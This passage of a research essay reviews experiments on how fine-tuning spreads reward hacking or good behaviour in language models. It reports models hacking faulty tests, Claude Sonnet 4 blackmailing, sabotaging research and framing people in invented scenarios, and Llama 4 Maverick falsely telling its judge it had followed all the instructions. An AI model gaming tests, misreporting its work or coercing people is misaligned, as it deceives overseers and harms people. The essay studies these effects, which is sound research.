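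The researchers first told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests by any means and had it write reasoning and solutions. It hacked 28% of the time. They threw away all the hacks, checked the rest partly by hand, and kept 146 honest solutions. They then removed the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions and the reasoning that came with them. On new problems of the same kind, it hacked significantly more often than before. When they left the instruction in place during training, the same solutions made it hack less.

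The reasoning appears to be the cause. The model mentioned the test cases in half of its reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified a wrong one in 20%. In one example, the task is to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expects 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considers adding a workaround for the faulty test, decides to start with the correct logic, and writes a correct one-line program. A grader that looks only at the program gives it full marks, and training then makes both the program and the thought of a workaround more likely.

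Training a model on the solutions alone would have tested this explanation directly, but Azarbal and colleagues didn't do that. They did train other models on the same data. Hacking increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates, but each model hacked more than it did after standard training. The effect therefore doesn't depend entirely on a hidden signature that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up from its own text.

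They also report that this training produced nearly as much hacking as standard training on only hacks. The comparison is less striking because the standard training kept the instruction to pass the tests in the prompt, which works like an inoculation. The experiment covers hacking on only one kind of task, so it doesn't show any change in behaviour elsewhere.

### Good answers with good reasons

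Anthropic used almost the same procedure in the opposite direction. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in invented scenarios, which it did 22% of the time on average. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant does not misbehave lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, kept only those in which the assistant behaved well, and removed the instructions before training. These responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation openly, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

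Both sets of examples showed good behaviour, so the improvement from 15% to 3% must come from something else in the text. Kutasov and colleagues credit the reasons, meaning the explanation that the user sees, since they turned off the model's separate private reasoning for all these datasets.

Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice produced similar results with 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the most effective version of the first approach. These conversations also differ more from the test scenarios, so success on the tests is better evidence of a general change. The most important step was having Claude revise each response to fit Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The rate was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. However, revision can improve the advice, tone and level of detail as well as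 the reasons, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) ran a smaller test with a cleaner control in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained Qwen3-4B to box its final answers to mathematics questions, a common way of laying out solutions, and measured how often it then boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas.

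| Training examples | Other answers boxed |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| With a neutral sentence in front | 62.5% |
| With the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |

Stating the rule had a large effect. But the neutral sentence, which says only that the question is one of a larger set, produced more than half of the increase, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other filler sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%. Worked solutions to the wrong problem had a similar effect in self-distillation, where extra text often helped regardless of its content. An experiment that compares examples with and without reasons will therefore overstate how much the content of the reasons contributes unless it also tests a version with irrelevant text, which Kutasov and colleagues did not do.

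De la Fuente and Conmy also trained a model to give weight to animal welfare. Training on responses that explained this concern made the model show more of it on new questions than training on responses that gave the same practical advice for ordinary reasons. This is closer to a test of the reasons' content, because both sets of responses gave reasons of some kind. But the behavior they measured partly consisted of giving the explanation, so the model could score higher just by repeating the kind of explanation it had read.

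Explanations can also work when they come before the examples. Researchers at Anthropic had two copies of a model read different documents about why an AI prefers certain cheeses, one set citing affordability and the other pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same list of cheese preferences, and each copy moved toward the value in its documents. Jose and Stastny got a similar result when they linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that an action's outcomes alone make it right or wrong. After learning to hack, the model gave more consequentialist reasons on ethical questions. They suspect that documents can create a new association fairly easily, but that a few hundred million tokens are not enough to override one the model already has, such as the link between hacking and misconduct.

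### Ordinary rubric training

No published experiment appears to have tested whether rubric training in medicine, science or research planning changes a model's behaviour outside those subjects. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models that learned to exploit a lenient judge, but they tested only the quality of the models' answers.

There are reasons to expect less spread than in *School of Reward Hacks*. In that paper, the request stated the grading method and the answer openly defeated the purpose. A medical model never sees its rubric, and the habits it picks up, such as adding warnings or covering more points, are hardly cheating. If the spread depends on an association between cheating and other bad conduct, a long and cautious answer may not trigger it. The same may be true of the corrupted mathematical solutions, because false arithmetic can make a model worse at arithmetic without teaching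 it to deceive.

Some rubric-trained habits are closer to deception. Llama 4 Maverick learned to tell its judge that it had followed all the instructions, and the judge accepted the claim. Rewarding such claims whether or not they are true seems more likely to affect a model's honesty than rewarding length. Learning to please a grader could also spread through a model's reasoning. When a model reasons before it answers and the judge is shown only the answer, training can reinforce reasoning about what graders reward, as it did with the 146 honest programs.

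The missing test would need fairly few resources. Researchers could take models trained on the same medical questions and rubrics, some with a weak judge and some with a strong one, and run them and the original model through the scenarios that Jose and Stastny used. More misconduct after training with the weak judge would suggest that exploiting the judge was the cause. Researchers would need several training runs for each judge. They should also repeat the scenarios with prompts that look like the medical training questions, because Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that any misconduct would be easiest to find there.
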